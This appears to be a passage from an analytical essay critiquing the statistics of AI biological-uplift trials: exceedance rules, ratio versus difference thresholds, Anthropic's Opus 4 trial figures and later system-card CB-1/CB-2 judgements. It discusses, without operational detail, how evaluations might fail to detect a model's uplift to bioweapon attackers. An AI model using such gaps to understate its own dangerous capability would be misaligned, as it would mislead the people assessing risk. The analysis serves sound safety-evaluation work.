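The paper gives no derivation for the 10%. It does explain another level, which applies to experts' estimates of how likely a model-assisted plan was to succeed. The researchers based that level on how often real plots succeeded. Their historical data contained no biological attack on the scale of the study's scenario, so for biology they used the share of plots that had led to a smaller attack, 4 out of 89. This level puts the grades in context, but it applies to the plans themselves and not to uplift, and internet-only plans might have exceeded it too.

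### What the exceedance rule can establish

Despite the framework's name, both statistical tests use no difference as the null hypothesis. The 10% condition applies to the observed gain, not to the lower end of its confidence interval. In the worked example, an observed gain of 1.05 points would be significant in a one-sided test, even after a correction for five tests, and would exceed a level of concern of 1.0. But its 90% interval would run from about 0.3 to 1.8, so the true gain could easily be below that level.

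If the true gain were exactly at the level of concern, the observed gain would fall below it about half the time, however many people took part. The correction may make a miss even more likely. The paper does not state how many tests it counted, but if the graders scored five steps of each biological plan on every metric, there were 29 metrics. With a standard deviation of 2 points, generative uplift would need an observed gain of about 1.1 points to be significant in a two-sided t-test corrected for 29 tests. A true gain of 1 point would be significant only about a third of the time, and the plans would still have to pass the revisionist comparison. In that case the 10% condition would add almost nothing, because any significant gain would already exceed it.

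Requiring both kinds of uplift, generative and revisionist, can also hide one of them. The researchers found that generative and revisionist results were significant in opposite directions in at least one domain. A model that helps people write plans from scratch but makes existing plans worse would not count as providing uplift under this rule, even though an attacker could use it only to write new plans.

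This makes the radiological alarm fairly credible and the three negative results less reassuring. "No material uplift" in biology means that the study did not demonstrate uplift under a demanding rule, which leaves open whether uplift was below 10%. The study was large enough to test that directly. With 49 plans in the treatment arm, 90 first-day plans for comparison and the same standard deviation of 2, an observed gain of 0.4 points or less would show that generative uplift was below 1 point. If the model had no effect, the study would observe a gain that small nearly 90% of the time. Likewise, in the retest of the radiological fixes, a result that falls short of the alarm is weaker evidence than one showing that uplift is below the level of concern.

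### Anthropic's trials and their two levels

Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 distinguishes rule-out evaluations, which are meant to show that a model is below a level of capability, from rule-in evaluations, which are meant to show that it is above one. For its plan-writing trial, Anthropic set two thresholds for the ratio of scores with the model to scores without it. A ratio of 5 or more, or "raw uplift" of 0.8 or more, would mean significant additional risk, and a ratio of 2.8 or less would keep risk acceptable.

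| Arm (8–10 people each) | Average score | Ratio to internet only | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 25% ± 13% | | |
| Internet plus Claude Sonnet 4 | 42% ± 11% | 1.70 | 17 points |
| Internet plus Claude Opus 4 | 63% ± 13% | 2.53 | 38 points |

Every participant had at least one critical failure. Opus 4's ratio was below 2.8, but Anthropic considered it too close to that figure to rule out the capability, so it applied the stricter safeguards. Anthropic concluded that Sonnet 4 did not meet the bar, and noted that the trial had used an earlier and probably less capable version of that model.

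A formal test supports the decision on Opus 4. The system card does not define its ± figures, so the intervals below cover two possible meanings. They assume nine people per arm and are rough, because averages from so few people may not follow a bell curve.

| If the ± figures are | 90% interval for Opus 4 | 90% interval for Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 95% margins of error | 1.7 to 4.6 | 1.1 to 3.1 |
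| Standard deviations | 1.9 to 3.7 | 1.2 to 2.5 |

Either way, the data do not show that Opus 4's uplift was below 2.8. They show this for Sonnet 4 only if the figures are standard deviations. Vaccaro and colleagues list Sonnet 4's uplift as non-significant, which fits better with the other meaning, and under that meaning the trial alone could not show that Sonnet 4's uplift was below 2.8. Anthropic also had expert red-teaming and automated tests that pointed to a less capable model.

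No model could have reached the upper level's ratio of 5, because the internet-only arm averaged 25% and even a perfect score with the model would give a ratio of only 4. If "raw uplift" means a difference in scores, 0.8 was also impossible, because the largest possible difference was 0.75. If it means the score itself, a model could have reached 0.8, which would be a ratio of 3.2.

### Ratios and differences at low baselines

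Vaccaro and colleagues recommend the ratio because it is easy to understand and has no units, so readers can compare studies with different scales. But the same ratio can describe very different changes:

| Score without the model | Score with the model | Ratio | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 5.0 | 4 points |
| 10% | 28% | 2.8 | 18 points |
| 25% | 63% | 2.5 | 38 points |
| 50% | 90% | 1.8 | 40 points |

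A low baseline also makes the ratio unstable. If the score with Opus 4 in Anthropic's trial had stayed the same, the ratio would have been above 5 with an internet-only average of 12%, the bottom of that arm's ± range, and 1.7 with an average of 38%, the top.

Ratios only make sense on a scale where zero means none of the thing measured. OpenAI graded accuracy from 1 to 10, where a rise from 2 to 3 is a ratio of 1.5. If the scale were relabelled 0 to 9, the same rise would be from 1 to 2, a ratio of 2, though the difference would still be 1 point.

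When nobody succeeds without the model, the ratio is infinite. Vaccaro and colleagues treat this as a "novel-capability flag" that calls for the highest level of scrutiny. That is reasonable if people cannot do the task unaided, but a small group without the model can also have no successes by chance. If everyone has a 2% chance of success and the model is useless, a study with 25 people per arm will have no successes without the model and at least one with it about 24% of the time.

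In the laboratory trial with 153 novices, so few people completed the core tasks that the 95% interval for the ratio of success rates reached 2.62. The trial therefore could not exclude a doubling of the success rate. The upper limit of the 90% interval for the difference, however, was only about 5 percentage points. Whether the trial is reassuring depends on whether the level of concern is set as a ratio or a difference.

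One way to choose a level of concern is to work backwards from harm. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) combines historical cases, expert interviews and forecasts in a model with six parameters. In its main scenario, AI raises the share of science and engineering graduates who could complete a demanding laboratory task from about 1% to 11%, and also helps with operational planning. Righetti estimates that, if nobody adds safeguards, the annual probability of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker would rise from 0.15% to 1.0%, or about 12,000 more expected deaths a year. The median estimate from eleven reviewers was a rise from 0.1% to 0.6%.

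Righetti expresses this level as a difference of 10 percentage points. A difference is convenient for such estimates because multiplying it by the number of people in a group gives the number who gain the ability. In the same scenario, the share of laboratory biologists with PhDs who could do the task doubles from 20% to 40%. This increase is larger than the graduates' in percentage points but much smaller as a ratio. Righetti assumes there are 20 million graduates and only 150,000 such biologists, which means that far more graduates than biologists gain the ability. The laboratory trial seems to rule out a 10-point gain, though its tasks were harmless and probably not equivalent to the one in Righetti's scenario.

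His estimates are very uncertain. The 90% range for the higher annual probability runs from 0.15% to 13%, and its lower end equals his central estimate of the risk without AI. A level of concern derived this way is still a judgement, but readers can see the assumptions behind it, which they can't do when the level is simply a round 10% of a grading scale.

### How such trials enter decisions now

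Anthropic has since put less emphasis on binary rule-in and rule-out thresholds for individual trials and more on an overall assessment of risk, according to *Section 2*, an outside summary of the April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview. Its decisions concern two capabilities, CB-1 (help with known chemical and biological weapons) and CB-2 (help with new ones).

The June 2026 card shows that finding uplift is no longer enough to decide whether a model crosses the threshold of concern. As copied in *claude fable 5*, the card states that Claude Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly uplift well-resourced attackers but did not cross the CB-2 threshold. Anthropic called this judgement much less clear than it was for earlier models. In August, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) listed an update to that threshold, which covers new weapons.

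In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 again assigned CB-1 but not CB-2, because the model differed only modestly from Claude Mythos 5.1 across many evaluations and shared several of its disqualifying weaknesses. This conclusion depends on Mythos 5.1 having been judged correctly. A series of modest improvements could also add up to a large one without any single comparison causing concern.

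An overall assessment can draw on evidence that a small trial misses, such as the kinds of mistakes a model makes, but it is harder to check because no one specifies in advance which result would change the decision. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, thezvi makes this complaint about the November 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, although he agrees that the model does not reach CB-2. Graders in its expert trial estimated that reproducing the participants' work without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. Of 32 participants, 27 said they could not have finished within 16 hours without it, but no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The graders' and participants' answers are estimates of uplift, not measured differences between trial arms, and thezvi asks what higher number would have crossed the threshold.
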